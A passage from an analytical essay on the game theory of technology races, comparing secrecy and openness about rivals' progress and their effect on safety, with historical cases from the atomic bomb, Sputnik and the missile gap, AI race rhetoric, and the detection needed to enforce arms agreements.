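If capabilities are public, the leader knows it can win and only has to decide how much safety it can afford. Call its lead Δ and its safety s. The laggard could match the leader's performance by choosing a safety level of s − Δ, so winning would be worth just under s − Δ to it. Losing is worth s(1 − e). The laggard therefore stays behind if

$$s - \Delta \le s(1-e), \quad \text{that is, if } s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

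The leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this, which is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is at least e.

When competitors can see each other's progress, close races are the dangerous ones, however capable the competitors are. Two competitors that are exactly level abandon safety altogether. With e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90% risk of disaster, whereas both competitors would be completely safe if they had capabilities above 2 and could not see each other's progress.

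The average risk for two competitors is

$$1-\frac{\mu}{3e} \ \text{ if } \mu < e, \qquad \frac{e}{\mu}-\frac{e^2}{3\mu^2} \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Here extra competitors always increase the danger, because the best two of a large group tend to be close. At e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two competitors to five raises the risk from 8% to 19%.

### Three cases compared

The table gives the chance of disaster for two competitors in each condition.

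| e | μ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 51.9% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 14.8% | 29.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 77.8% | 66.7% |

In all three, the danger is lowest when competitors don't know their own capability. Such a competitor has an even chance of winning, so it always has something to lose by being careless. But Emery-Xu and colleagues regard this condition as a lower bound on what states know, since a state usually has some idea of how to build the technology it is pursuing. The practical choice is between private and public information.

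Knowing a rival's progress makes almost no difference to the risk in the first row, but doubles it in the second. Under secrecy, the winner is weak only if both competitors are weak, and the chance of this is inversely proportional to the square of μ. Under openness, the leader cuts safety whenever its rival is close, and the chance of this is inversely proportional to μ itself. The ratio between the two risks therefore grows as capability matters more. At μ = 30, the risk is 0.15% under secrecy and 3.3% under openness.

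In the third row, openness lowers the risk instead. Capability cannot exceed 0.5, so under secrecy even the strongest possible competitor chooses a safety level of only 0.33. Under openness, a lead of 0.25 is enough for a safety level of 0.5. Low enmity strengthens this effect, because a laggard that doesn't much mind losing is easy to discourage once it can see that it is behind. At e = 0.1 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 70% under secrecy and 19% under openness.

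Setting the formulas equal shows how large μ has to be before openness becomes the more dangerous condition.

| Enmity e | Openness is riskier if μ is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.44 |
| 0.75 | 1.57 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 |
| 0.25 | 2.17 |
| 0.1 | 4.07 |

Openness is safer below the threshold, except at e = 1, where the two conditions are equally dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging competitors to share more of what they know when enmity and μ are both low, and to keep it to themselves otherwise.

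Emery-Xu and colleagues print a different condition for openness to be riskier, and it appears to contain a mistake. When μ is at least 1 + e, the formulas above give

$$\mu > \frac{(1+e)^2+e^2}{3e},$$

while the published version has (1 + e) cubed. At e = 1 and μ = 3, the cubed version would make secrecy and openness equally dangerous, but the risks are 14.8% and 29.6%.

### Why luck favours openness

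All these figures assume unlimited decisiveness, which means a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the comparison between secrecy and openness changes when decisiveness, m, is lower.

Two level competitors show why. Each wins half the time. Cutting safety by ε raises a competitor's chance of winning by mε/4, which is worth mεse/4, and costs it ε/2 in extra risk. The two are equal when

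$$s = \frac{2}{em}.$$

With e = 1, evenly matched competitors choose full safety if m is 2 or less, a safety level of 0.4 if m is 5, and 0.2 if m is 10. Their safety level approaches zero only as m grows without limit.

The next table shows what happens as the gap between two competitors widens when both can see it, with e = 1 and m = 5. The last column gives the risk in Armstrong's version, in which luck plays no part.

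| Gap Δ | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Chance of disaster | Chance without luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 69% | 47% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 80% | 17% | 0% |

Disclosing progress leads rivals to take fewer risks if they turn out to be far apart and more if they turn out to be close. When luck also affects who wins, close races are much less dangerous, but lopsided ones are somewhat more dangerous because a careless laggard sometimes wins.

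A greater role for luck reduces the danger less under secrecy than under openness. A weak competitor that cannot see its rival's progress never learns that the race is hopeless, so it keeps taking risks as decisiveness (m) falls, and luck lets it win more often. For μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate that openness is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. As m approaches zero, competitors choose full safety under both openness and secrecy.

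High decisiveness is therefore necessary but not sufficient for openness to be riskier. The thresholds in the previous table all assume unlimited decisiveness, and openness is still safer below them. The values that Emery-Xu and colleagues chose lie almost exactly on a threshold. As m grows without limit, the two risks converge again at about 49.5%, so in their main example secrecy is safer only over a middle range of m. A crossover at m = 6 for one pair of values is also weak evidence of where it would fall for a real technology, since nobody has measured m.

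Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness suits the early stages of research, when decisiveness is low, and secrecy suits the final stages. This would be hard to put into practice, because rivals that have watched each other for years would still know roughly where each of them stands after their programmes become secret.

### Four historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four cases, sorted by whether the rivals' progress was visible and how far the laggard was behind a capable leader.

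| Case | Progress | Gap | Risk they assign |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's nuclear programme | Hidden | Small | Low |
| Race for intercontinental missiles | Hidden | Large | High |
| Space race | Visible | Small | High |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Visible | Large | Low |

The classification is meant to show how much risk the laggard takes. But in the model, a laggard does not become careful when it sees that it is far behind. Its safety falls from 0.40 to 0.25 as the gap widens in the example with m = 5. Openness reduces the danger in a lopsided race because the leader can be more careful and will probably still win. This matters most for the treaty, which offered civilian technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons. Those states stayed out of the race, an option the model does not include.

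Sputnik is the best of the four because the same race can be compared before and after one side's progress became visible. In 1955 the American and Soviet governments each announced that they would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a programme of scientific cooperation planned for 1957 and 1958. The Americans underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower did not make speed a priority. His administration chose Vanguard, a Navy project that ran late. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, Vanguard became urgent. On 6 December, in its first attempt to orbit a satellite, the rocket lost thrust and exploded on the launch pad in front of the press. The first American satellite, Explorer 1, reached orbit on 31 January 1958.

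This fits the prediction that rivals who discover they are close will speed up. The failed launch may also be an example of haste, since nobody had flown a complete Vanguard before. But Explorer 1 went up on an Army rocket. The Army had flown a similar rocket in September 1956, with an inert top stage because it did not have permission to try for orbit. The Americans responded within four months largely because they already had a suitable rocket, and they did not need to cut safety to catch up.

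Besides revealing a gap, Sputnik showed that Soviet rockets were powerful enough to threaten American cities, and it turned satellites into a contest for prestige. Both would also have raised enmity, so we cannot use the case to separate the effect of information from the effect of higher stakes. The case also differs from the model because an exploding satellite launcher harms its owner, while a disaster in the model harms every competitor.

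South Africa fits less well. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that it pursued nuclear weapons from 1971, put secrecy ahead of speed, assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. It then dismantled all six. They argue that secrecy kept rivals from starting their own programmes and kept the international response moderate. South Africa's bombs were simple fission devices that fired one piece of enriched uranium into another, although Emery-Xu and colleagues call the first one thermonuclear. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme to parliament in March 1993. He described the six bombs as a limited deterrent and justified them by citing the Soviet threat in southern Africa and the Cuban troops in Angola.

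South Africa had no obvious rival in a nuclear race. The superpowers had possessed nuclear weapons for decades, so the gap with them was enormous, and its African neighbours had no bomb programmes to accelerate. Its programme was also not completely secret. The United States grew suspicious when South Africa refused international inspection of its nuclear plants, and stopped selling it nuclear fuel. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and pressure from several governments led South Africa to abandon the test. Those governments were much too strong to feel they were in a race with South Africa, so the episode is some evidence that openness restrains a weak state facing strong ones. It does not show whether secrecy calms closely matched rivals.

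The missile race has a different problem, because the United States believed it was far behind when it was ahead. In all four cases, the evidence is about how fast and how much states built. Only the hurried Vanguard launch shows a state taking less care, which is what the model is about. The cases illustrate the argument, but they are too few and too different to test it.

### When rivals can watch and respond

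Competitors in these models choose their level of safety once, so information can only change how they run the race. In a longer race, openness has a further use because each competitor can watch the other and react. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Knowledge of how to use the technology safely advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

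Suppose safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed. A firm's profits grow by 40% a year if it races and its rival stands still, and a rival's racing lowers that growth by 30 percentage points. The firms discount future profits at 20% a year. Assume also that the risk is the same however far the leader is ahead of safety knowledge.

- If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow by 5%. Racing is therefore better for both when the risk of disaster is below 5% a year, and no agreement to slow down would last.
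- A firm that slows to the safe pace while its rival races gives up 20 points of growth. If the risk is above 20% a year, slowing down is worth it even then, so racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.
- Between 5% and 20%, both racing and keeping pace are equilibria, much as in the assurance game.

Secrecy matters in the middle range. Suppose a firm can hide its progress for some time before it deploys the technology, and its rival starts racing once it discovers the breach. A longer delay lets the cheating firm build a bigger lead. In this example, restraint can survive a delay of up to about five months if the risk is 6% a year, 2.4 years if it is 10%, and almost six years if it is 15%. Fudenberg and Koh also find that joint racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay, so visibility makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. They assume that firms cause no danger until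 they deploy. If secret development were itself dangerous, a long delay would be worse than these figures suggest.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper by the same economists, considers firms that can stop for good. The firm that stops first falls behind until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If detection is too slow, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop in time, provided the risk eventually outweighs the profit from going further. But when a firm has only moderate trust that its rival is rational, faster detection can at first eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early, because it makes waiting for the rival to stop more attractive. Even faster detection restores that equilibrium.

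The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han suggests the same use for openness. In the evolutionary model they fitted to it, when the risk of a setback is high, the players who come to dominate are those who stay safe as long as their rival does, which requires seeing what the rival is doing. All the participants could see their rival's actions, so the experiment does not show what would have happened under secrecy.

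Neither of the conditions that Armstrong and colleagues compare covers espionage, because a spy may tell one side everything while the other still knows only its own progress. Spies also steal methods, which changes the gap between the two sides. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. In the example with m = 5, halving a laggard's gap from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of disaster from 17% to 47%.

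In these models, openness means only that competitors learn each other's capability, but real disclosure often includes knowledge of how to make the technology safe. If a published method lets every competitor take more care without losing speed, its benefit could outweigh the harm from showing rivals how close they are. Competitors could try to publish safety methods while keeping their overall progress secret, although the same research often reveals both.

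Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust, and therefore agreements, between competitors. Their formulas can be used to estimate how far openness would have to reduce enmity to be as safe as secrecy. At μ = 1.5 and e = 1, secrecy lowers the risk by only two percentage points, and openness would have to reduce enmity from 1 to 0.95. At μ = 3, where secrecy halves the risk, openness would have to reduce it to 0.47.

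## Why rivals hide or exaggerate their progress

Governments largely decide how much a rival can see. They classify research, parade missiles and sometimes lie. Fearon's account of war makes this puzzling, because two states that showed each other their real strength could often reach a bargain that suited both. Lindsey (2015) points out in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that soldiers and leaders have found many ways to prove their strength without sacrificing much. A state that stays silent or boasts must therefore expect to gain something by it.

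### Hiding strength before a negotiation or a war

Fearon assumes that each side knows things the other doesn't. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) explain where this private information could come from. In their models, two states start with no secrets, invest in military strength, and then bargain. If the bargaining fails, they fight, and the result depends on what both have built. They find that, in a large class of such models, each state has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its exact strength, even though this uncertainty creates a risk of war.

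A simplified example shows why. Two states, A and B, dispute territory worth 100. Only A can arm, at a cost of 10, and B makes a single offer without seeing whether A has armed. If they fight, A gets 50 and B gets 30 when A has armed, and A gets 20 and B gets 60 when it hasn't.

- If B were sure that A had armed, it would offer 50. But A could then save the 10 and collect the 50 anyway.
- If B were sure that A had not armed, it would offer 20. But A would then do better to arm and fight, which would leave it with 40 after paying for the weapons.

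Neither belief can last, so in equilibrium both choose at random. A arms 60% of the time, and B offers 50 two times out of three. War breaks out when B makes the low offer to an armed A, which happens 20% of the time. If B could see whether A was arming, A would always arm, B would always offer 50, and they would never fight. A averages 40 in both cases, so it gains nothing from secrecy overall. What it saves by sometimes not arming is offset by the times B makes the low offer and an unarmed A has to accept 20 instead of 50. But as long as B can't see what A is doing, A has to remain unpredictable.

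According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Kydd found in a 2000 model that states seen as weak tend to arm in private to get better terms. Strong states have a different reason to hide their strength. In most theories of crisis bargaining, a strong state has to convince its opponent that it isn't bluffing. But Slantchev (2010) notes in *Feigning Weakness* that such a state also benefits from surprise in a war if its opponent has underestimated it. Revealing its strength would win it a better deal but would also help the enemy prepare.

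### Escaping a preventive attack

A state building a powerful weapon is most exposed to attack just before it finishes. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that can invest in a large military advantage and a rival that can attack first to stop it. When the rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of attack deters the investment and there is no war. When the investment can escape detection, the state is tempted to finish the weapon in secret, before its rival can stop it. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

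Suppose a rival would lose 30 if the other state got the new weapon and 6 if it fought a preventive war. The rival should attack whenever it thinks the chance of a secret programme is above 20%. At that threshold, four out of five attacks would hit a state that was not building the weapon. If the war would set the rival back only 3, the threshold would fall to 10%, so a rival that expects smaller losses from war needs less evidence to attack. Secrecy therefore protects states that are arming, but it exposes other states to attack unless they can prove they are not arming.

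### Deterrence by doubt

Some states that have no advanced weapons choose not to prove it. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power, A, that has advanced weapons and a small power, B, that initially has none. B can invest in a weapons programme that may or may not succeed, and A sees neither the investment nor the result. Inspectors would always determine correctly whether B is armed, but B decides whether to admit them. A then decides whether to attack.

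Each side also has a secret that no inspector could uncover. A may be a dove that never wants to attack, a hawk that attacks whether or not B is armed, or an opportunist that would attack B only if it were unarmed. B is probably normal, but there is a small chance that it is "crazy" and might share its weapons with terrorists. Although revealing its weapons would scare off an opportunist, an armed B doesn't do so because A might take the revelation as a sign that B is crazy and attack to remove the danger.

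Ambiguity can leave B with less reason to arm. If A can see B's weapons, they prevent some attacks. If A can't see them, they only reduce the harm from attacks that happen. A rough example, which ignores the rare crazy type and the small cost of inspections, gives A a 40% chance of being a dove, 50% of being an opportunist and 10% of being a hawk. An attack does 10 units of harm to B if it is unarmed and 2 if it is armed. The weapons programme costs 1.8 units and works half the time. Opportunists' gains from attacking are spread evenly between zero and the harm that B's weapons would do to them.

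| | A can see B's weapons | A cannot see them |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that B tries to arm | 100% | 60% |
| Chance that B is armed | 50% | 30% |
| Chance that A attacks | 35% | 45% |
| B's average loss, including the programme | 4.9 | 4.5 |

Ambiguity makes B less likely to have the weapons and leaves it slightly better off, although attacks are more common. About one time in ten, an opportunist attacks an armed B that it would have left alone had it known about the weapons. Baliga and Sjöström call these attacks costly mistakes. With other values, the mistakes outweigh what B saves, and ambiguity benefits only A, the big power. If weapons are so expensive that B would not try to build them in full view, A gains nothing from ambiguity. This is the conventional case for inspections.

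Of the three kinds of big power, doves and hawks have already decided what to do, so they would rather keep B in doubt and less inclined to arm. The third kind, opportunists, want to know whether B is armed. In one equilibrium, opportunists therefore send a tough message that amounts to a demand for inspections, even though it makes B more likely to arm. Doves and hawks both send conciliatory messages, so a friendly message can come from the most aggressive kind of rival.

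Baliga and Sjöström's main example is Iraq, which had chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and seems to have been deliberately vague at both times. Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that there were no such weapons left, but rejected a suggestion that he remove all doubt, because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. The United States invaded in 2003 and found none. Debs and Monteiro's model fits the invasion better, since the United States attacked because it suspected Iraq had weapons, whereas the opportunist in Baliga and Sjöström's model attacks because it suspects its rival has none.

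But Saddam had more than one enemy. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel, 2015) models a state with one adversary that would attack if it looked weak and another that would attack if it seemed to be growing strong. Ambiguity can then be an equilibrium, depending on how hawkish the two adversaries are and how good their intelligence is. American investigators later concluded that Saddam had worried chiefly about Iran, which fits this pattern. Israel's silence about its nuclear weapons may similarly deter attack without inviting sanctions or encouraging its neighbours to build their own.

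### Hiding that it can be done, or showing that one is ahead

Sometimes the most valuable secret is that a technology works. Suppose a state thinks there is a 20% chance that a weapon is feasible, that the weapon would be worth 10, and that it can only find out by spending 4 on a full programme. The expected benefit is 2, less than the 4 it would spend, so the state doesn't try. If a rival demonstrates the weapon, the state can expect a benefit of 10 from the same spending, so the programme becomes worthwhile. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that many physicists at first doubted whether to pursue a bomb, because separating the uranium seemed to need an impossibly large industry. After Hiroshima, every government knew that a bomb was feasible, and Stalin ordered an all-out programme within weeks.

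A leader may instead want to display its progress, so that the laggard gives up. If the prize is worth 10 and staying in the race costs 3, a laggard will continue if it thinks it has an even chance of winning, but stop if it learns that its chance is only 20%. *Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2024) studies a contest in which the leader needs one more breakthrough and the laggard needs two. The organiser decides whether to announce the laggard's first breakthrough. Chen and Liu find that the laggard never gives up earlier when the organiser keeps this breakthrough secret than when the organiser announces it. This supports display only indirectly, because the organiser reveals the laggard's progress, not the leader's.

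Revealing progress helps only a leader that is well ahead. A rival that learns it is close behind has more reason to continue, and may cut back on safety to catch up. If leaders can prove their claims, those with the largest leads will do so, and rivals will assume that any leader who stays silent has a smaller lead. If nobody can check the claims, every competitor has a reason to exaggerate.

### The secret of fission

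The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, after fleeing from Germany to England. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), leading British physicists responded coolly because they found secrecy alien to science and thought a chain reaction would not work, which was true of the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind.

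The news in January 1939 that German chemists had split the uranium nucleus made the danger much more concrete. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough neutrons to cause further splits. Szilard, by then in New York, urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

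On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris to warn him that a cable asking for secrecy might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about other matters. He said he was working on fission but did not mention secrecy. The French concluded that they had competition. When no cable came, they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

By then the Columbia physicists had the same result. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and soon afterwards asked the journal to delay publication. When the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that the number of neutrons was still unpublished, and that Joliot would have to agree to secrecy if the Americans kept withholding their papers, because they would know his results without his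 knowing theirs.

Szilard and his friends then made a more careful offer in a telegram signed by the physicist Victor Weisskopf. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. British physicists agreed to help, the Washington laboratory that had seen some neutrons promised to withhold future papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

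Joliot refused to join a pact to withhold publication. According to Weart, he and his colleagues believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away, and needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to the pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group, and they expected privately circulated papers to leak. The American government's 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, gives a narrower reason: one letter had already appeared in an American journal.

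Part of this was an assurance problem, and a message from Fermi or Bohr might have eased it. But the French also had reasons to publish even if everyone else stayed silent. On 22 April they published their neutron count, which showed that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Ord notes that a secret German meeting on fission followed a week later, and a secret war office project immediately after that. A German bomb was still far from certain, but from then on there was some basis for fearing one.

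#### What silence revealed

Physicists outside Germany and the Soviet Union stopped publishing in 1940, as war made the danger harder to dismiss. The important results they withheld that spring included Fermi and Herbert Anderson's finding that carbon could slow the neutrons in a reactor, and Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls's finding that a bomb would need a quantity of uranium-235 small enough to isolate. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and got more than twice Fermi's value. The German project concluded that carbon would not work and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Publishing Fermi's figure might have exposed the mistake, so this is probably the secrecy campaign's clearest success, although Germany also gave its project far fewer resources than the United States did.

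The same silence alerted the Soviet Union. In 1940 Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium can split spontaneously. No American responded in print, although JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller, describes the paper as directly relevant to hundreds of nuclear physicists. Flyorov looked through journals in early 1942 and found that the leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin in April to warn him. Soviet spies had already reported on the British work. The Soviet Union resumed its own project on a small scale in 1943.

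#### A race against a rival that had stopped

Fear of Germany started the American atomic bomb project, but it moved slowly at first. Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939, but Ord records that the work then spent years in a badly run committee with little money. The United States spent about $15 million in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. The large effort began around 1942. *Are you really in a race?* points out that Germany decided against a large effort of its own that same year. The Americans didn't know this, and secrecy on both sides kept each from learning much about the other.

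The Alsos mission, an intelligence unit that followed the Allied armies through Europe and questioned scientists, discovered how little progress Germany had made toward an atomic bomb. In Strasbourg in November 1944 it captured papers showing that the Germans had not even built a working reactor, and further captures in the spring of 1945 confirmed this. The United States continued its own bomb project and dropped two atomic bombs on Japan three months after Germany surrendered.

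Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the bomb project only to deter Germany from using a bomb of its own. He left at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying to build one. He was the only scientist to resign on these grounds, and officials asked him not to tell his colleagues why. He later recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues mistakenly quote this as a letter to Roosevelt, who died in 1945.

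*Are you really in a race?* goes too far, at least for the early years, in treating the whole Manhattan Project as a mistake about the rival. Germany set up its own project in 1939 and had good physicists, and nobody outside could have known what it would decide in 1942. It is fairer to say that the Americans kept racing for more than two years after the danger had passed, and that learning it had passed changed very little.

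#### Who was kept in the dark

Groves's secrecy had several audiences, and it worked much better on some than on others.

| Audience | What the Americans hid | What the audience learned |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Technical results and the size of the project | Very little |
| Soviet Union | The project and the design of the bombs | A great deal, through spies |
| Britain | Much technical work, from early 1943 | More after an agreement in August 1943 |
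| Congress and the public | The purpose and most of the cost | A few congressional leaders learned in 1944, and nearly everyone else in August 1945 |
| Project staff | Work in other sections | What their own work required, and some gossip |

Soviet agents in the Manhattan Project, most of them motivated by political conviction, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb and methods for enriching uranium. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* attributes the failure to stop them partly to divided responsibility for counter-espionage and partly to a shortage of talent, which kept the project from being selective in hiring. It also concludes that the project's leaders prioritized avoiding domestic political oversight over preventing espionage.

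Stalin knew about the bomb before Harry Truman, who learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. A race can justify keeping secrets from a rival but not from one's own institutions, though both kinds of secrecy use the same measures. Internal secrecy can even slow a project down. When Britain sent its finding that a bomb was feasible, the head of the American committee filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. An Australian physicist from the British project had to fly over to find out why nobody had answered.

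### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik two months later. In 1958 it decided not to build its first missile in large numbers, because the missile was cumbersome and took many hours to prepare for launch. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, still exaggerated the country's missile force, telling journalists in November 1959 that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. Such boasts required almost no spending and could bring some of the benefits of a large force, including a stronger bargaining position in the dispute over Berlin.

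American intelligence agencies had little evidence to check Soviet claims against, and their guesses tended to suit their own budgets. In August 1960 the Army and Navy forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 50 intercontinental missiles by the middle of 1961. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American ones, forecast about 200. Flights by U-2 spy planes had found no large deployment, and President Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap. But he was unwilling to reveal how he knew, so he could not refute John F. Kennedy, who campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. The Soviet government knew that the gap was imaginary and had tracked the planes on radar, but American voters did not know either fact.

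The United States recovered its first film capsule from a satellite in August 1960, and by September 1961 satellite photographs had led its intelligence agencies to cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was about four. The United States had several dozen intercontinental missiles and about 80 missiles on submarines. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, exposed Khrushchev's bluff by announcing in a speech that the United States was well ahead.

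The build-up continued anyway, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles and 656 on submarines. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that year that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. Bad information helped start the build-up, but it is only part of the explanation, because McNamara approved much of the force after the new estimates had arrived. The Air Force had asked for many more missiles and Kennedy had promised a build-up, so the better information came too late to overcome the commitments already made.

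Khrushchev's exaggeration hurt the Soviet Union by helping to provoke an American build-up that it could not match for years. Its shortage of long-range missiles was one of his reasons for sending shorter-range ones to Cuba in 1962. The Soviet Union later built up at great expense, and by 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, doubt about a small power's weapons can substitute for having them and save it the expense of building them. Exaggeration serves a country much less well when its rival is rich and can respond by building more weapons.

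### Can talk of a race start one?

Speeches that encourage false beliefs about a rival can also drive a build-up. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, distinguished the danger of a race in artificial intelligence from that of race rhetoric, which can encourage developers to neglect safety and make cooperation harder even if nobody is racing yet. Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, argued that the evidence for a Chinese sprint to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was weak, and that American claims about a race could help bring one about.

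Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give examples of race rhetoric in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work as well as the most competent people. President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking China.

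Suppose a state loses 1 unit by racing against a rival that isn't racing, and 3 units by failing to race against one that is. It should race if it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is above 25%, so at 20% it should hold back. But if it announces a race anyway, and the announcement raises that chance to 50%, racing becomes the better choice, even though the state had no good reason to start.

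One counterargument is that some rivals race regardless of what anyone says about them. Rhetoric did not cause the German bomb project of 1939, and the Soviet Union pursued the bomb from 1943 while the Americans were trying to keep theirs secret. A state that dismisses such a rival as a product of rhetoric may lose time it cannot recover. Rendall and colleagues themselves list being overtaken among the dangers of an AI race, but they point out that racing does not protect against this, because at most one side can win.

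The harm from ignoring a real race also depends on what a state does while it holds back. A small British committee established that an atomic bomb was feasible before anyone had spent much, so it was possible to prepare without rushing. Satellites eventually showed who was ahead in missiles. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that measures of its capabilities are often wrong. It will therefore be easier for a government to believe in a race, or deny one, if it wants to.

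## How much detection an agreement needs

Rivals that want to end a race need to know whether the other side is keeping its word. Monitoring means collecting evidence of what a party does, and verification means judging from that evidence whether the party is keeping the agreement. During the Cold War, the superpowers disagreed about how much verification was enough. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the American arms control agency called verification "the critical element" of arms control, while the Soviet Union said in a statement that it wanted only what was truly necessary, "no more, no less". Game theory can give rough estimates of how much is necessary, based on what a cheater could win, how quickly, and what would happen to it afterwards.

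### How repetition enforces an agreement

Restraint can be rational even in a prisoner's dilemma if the rivals expect to keep dealing with each other, because each would abandon the agreement if it discovered a breach.

Here is an example with invented numbers. In each period, a state gets 3 if both comply and 5 if it cheats while the other complies. Once a state discovers cheating, both arm permanently and get 1 each per period. The discount factor, δ, is 0.9, so a payoff next period counts for 90% as much as the same payoff today. In any one period, a state discovers its rival's cheating with probability q.

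1. Complying forever is worth 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.9² × 3 and so on, which adds up to 30.
2. By the same sum, mutual arming forever is worth 10.
3. A state that cheats for one period gets 5 now. What follows is worth 10 if its rival has discovered the cheating and 30 if not, so the total is 5 + 0.9 × (10q + 30(1 − q)), or 32 − 18q.
4. Cheating doesn't pay if 32 − 18q is at most 30, so q must be at least 1/9, or about 11%.

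The threshold is the same for a state that plans to go on cheating until its rival finds out. With q at 11% that would take nine periods on average, but the state would then lose the benefits of the agreement for good. In general,

$$q \ge \frac{1-\delta}{\delta} \times \frac{G}{L},$$

where G is what a state gains from one period of cheating and L is what it loses in each period of punishment. Both are 2 in the example. Less patient states need closer watching. At δ = 0.7, q must be at least 43%, and at δ = 0.5 detection must be certain. A government may be impatient because it expects to lose power, or because it expects the rivalry to end soon.

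### When cheating can win outright

In this example a cheater gains a little each period and can never win. In a technology race it might achieve breakout, which means reaching the forbidden capability before the other side can respond. Let λ be the chance per period that secret arming achieves this, and set it at 0.1. Let W be the total value of breakout to the cheater. One period of cheating is now worth

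$$5 + 0.9\,[\,0.1W + 0.9\,(10q + 30(1-q))\,] = 29.3 + 0.09W - 16.2q.$$

If W is 50, this comes to 33.8 − 16.2q, so q must be at least 23%. If W is 200, it comes to 47.3 − 16.2q. Even when q is 1, that is 31.1, more than the 30 from complying. Detection that is certain still doesn't deter cheating here because it comes at the end of the period, after the cheater has had its one-in-ten chance at the prize.

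Suppose instead that the monitoring state detects the cheating early enough to stop that period's attempt. The table compares the two cases.

| Value of breakout W | Least q if detection comes after the attempt | Least q if detection comes before it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23% | 19% |
| 100 | 51% | 34% |
| 200 | Impossible | 52% |
| 1,000 | Impossible | 85% |

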